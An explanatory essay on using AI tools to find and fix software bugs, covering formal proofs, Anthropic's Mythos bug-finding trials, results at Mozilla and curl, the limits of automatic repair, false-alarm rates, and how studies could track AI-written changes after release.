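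Proofs protect only the parts of a program that they cover. A post on the blog kirancodes describes lean-zip, a file-compression program with proofs that its compression and decompression work. A 156-byte ZIP file with a declared content size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The bug was in the code that reads the file's header, which the proofs did not cover.

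AI systems have made proofs much easier to attempt. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, a 2026 paper, reports that Claude Code proved programs correct against sound specifications for 87.5% of the problems in CLEVER, a benchmark for verified code, and wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8%. Each problem in the benchmark comes with a stated purpose, so researchers can judge whether a specification fits it. In ordinary work, somebody has to decide what the code should do, such as whether a setting of 0 should publish nothing or everything. If the specification is wrong, a proof that the code meets it won't catch the error.

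### How much it helps to know the rule

Anthropic measured this difficulty with 21 known logic bugs from four open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The company gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty source code and had it search for the bugs with four methods. In half the trials, the company also gave the model the rule that the code broke. One of the methods, symbolic execution, treats inputs as unknowns and works out which values would make the program take each path.

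| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution with AI help | 0 | 2 |

With the rule, the model also found 13 bugs by reading the code during the symbolic execution trials, but the tool confirmed only two of them. So most of the difficulty was in working out what the code was supposed to do. Teams that write down such rules when they request a change may make later checks much more effective.

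Some of the successes may be due to memory, since recent models could recall eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024 without seeing any code. However, the newer Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model had recognised. The scoring was also generous. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt, and a bug counted as found if any of them made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently. A team looking for an undiscovered bug has no repaired version to compare, so it cannot use this test to identify the input that exposes the bug.

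### AI bug finders in deployed software

In 2026, AI tools began to find many security flaws in software that people had used for years. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Claude Mythos Preview identified 271 security bugs fixed in version 150 of the Firefox browser. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

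One flaw was 20 years old and another was 15. A third, which fuzzers had missed for years, involved a web table with more than 65,535 rows, the maximum a 16-bit number can count. In Mozilla's earlier trials, older models only read the code and produced too many false alarms to be practical. The newer system must build and run a test case that demonstrates each bug, which removes most speculation.

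The tools did less well on curl, a data transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a Mythos report in May listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity, and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The report also listed about 20 bugs without security implications, and hardly any of those were false alarms. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so fewer easy-to-find bugs remained.

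Anthropic's own figures are more favourable. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes using Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% valid, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. The model was therefore much better at identifying flaws than at rating their severity. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a later check of 97 previously unreviewed findings, of which 85 met the criteria for disclosure, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid.

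By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic had reported to them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the small number of patches suspicious and criticised the company for withholding details. Anthropic said the number was small because most reports were recent and maintainers were overloaded. Mozilla's fixes are independent evidence that many such findings are real, but outsiders can't check the totals until Anthropic publishes the individual cases.

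Human capacity now limits how many findings lead to repairs. Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October and had reviewed about 6,000, according to its *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, received just over 400 reports in 12 months from all sources, including AI tools, and 43 of them led to a published vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a project in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports.

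Automatic repair is less dependable. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* cites a study by the security company 1Password in which AI systems fully fixed complex vulnerabilities, without materially changing the program's behaviour, only 26.0% of the time. Critics objected that some prompts had told the systems to apply the wrong fix or had forbidden testing. The critics' own review found that 86% of the patches blocked the supplied attack. Both figures can be right, since a patch can stop one attack but leave the flaw exploitable by another or break something else. Installing such patches in a hurry can also cause outages.

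These results are weak evidence of how often AI-written code is faulty, because people wrote much of the scanned code. They also concern security flaws, many of which cause a crash or memory error that software can detect. Bugs such as a wrong price or a missing reminder are harder to confirm.

### Checking AI-written code before release

Teams can also use the same tools before release. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that an AI agent at Google found an exploitable flaw in the database SQLite before the flaw reached an official release. In *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, Felsing (2026) describes how the database company Materialize runs an agent on every pull request that is ready for review. Stenberg says that AI reviewers regularly catch problems in curl's pull requests, and that the project uses them in addition to human reviewers. Mozilla plans to scan patches as developers submit them.

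Early checks can catch a fault while the author still remembers the change, and before any customer encounters it or any attacker has time to find it. Stenberg also notes that AI tools can detect comments that contradict the code.

But alarms about new changes are likely to be wrong more often than alarms from a first scan of old code, which may contain decades of accumulated faults. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes contain a hidden defect, and a tool finds half of them but also flags 5% of the 980 sound changes. It raises 10 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 17% of its alarms are correct. A runnable test case makes each alarm quicker to check, but it can't show whether the behaviour was intended. A tool built on the same model that wrote the code may also misread the request in the same way.

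These tools are therefore best used as an additional check with its own sources of information, such as written rules, the old version's behaviour and real data. A clean result does not show that a change is free of defects. In Anthropic's test, AI review with the strongest model tested, Mythos 5.2, missed six of the 21 bugs when nobody supplied the rule.

### Following changes after acceptance

An evaluation has to track changes after deployment to show whether these checks reduce harm to users. Existing studies of public code infer who or what wrote a change from the traces left behind, and they usually start tracking it when it is merged. A company could record authorship as the code is written, along with the model version, the share of generated lines, later human edits and who reviewed the change. It could start tracking when the change first reaches users and record how often they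 run the code, since unused code causes no incidents.

Researchers would then follow each change for the same period, perhaps 180 days, and leave out any change that had not completed it. A 90-day period would have missed the Microsoft fault, which caused its outage after more than three months. Researchers would find more hidden defects with a longer period, but the models may be out of date by the time the results arrive.

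The main outcomes would be bug fixes, reverts and incidents per 1,000 changes, with harm measured separately. Engineers would trace each one to the change that caused it, without knowing who or what wrote that change. A revert should count only if it undoes that specific change because of a fault. When Becker and colleagues tested Meta's filters, they labelled changes as bad if they were "reverted, abandoned, or flagged for changes", but warned that an accepted change may contain bugs and an abandoned one may have none.

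The fairest comparison would assign suitable tasks to people or agents at random. It would need many tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of changes in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of changes that go wrong in the two groups. Detecting a rise in later bug fixes from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 changes per group. Detecting a rise in incidents from 0.1% to 0.15% takes about 78,000, which only a large company or several companies together could supply. Both numbers assume that changes fail independently.

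Researchers could estimate how many defects nobody has noticed by searching a sample of changes from each group twice, with a different method each time. Suppose human testers find 40 defects and an AI tool finds 30, with 12 in common. The tool found 30% of the testers' defects, so if the searches are independent, it probably found about 30% of all defects, and the total is about 100. The two searches found 58 between them, so about 42 remain hidden. If the testers and the tool tend to notice the same defects, the overlap will be larger and the estimate too low. With 24 in common, for example, the estimated total would be only 50.
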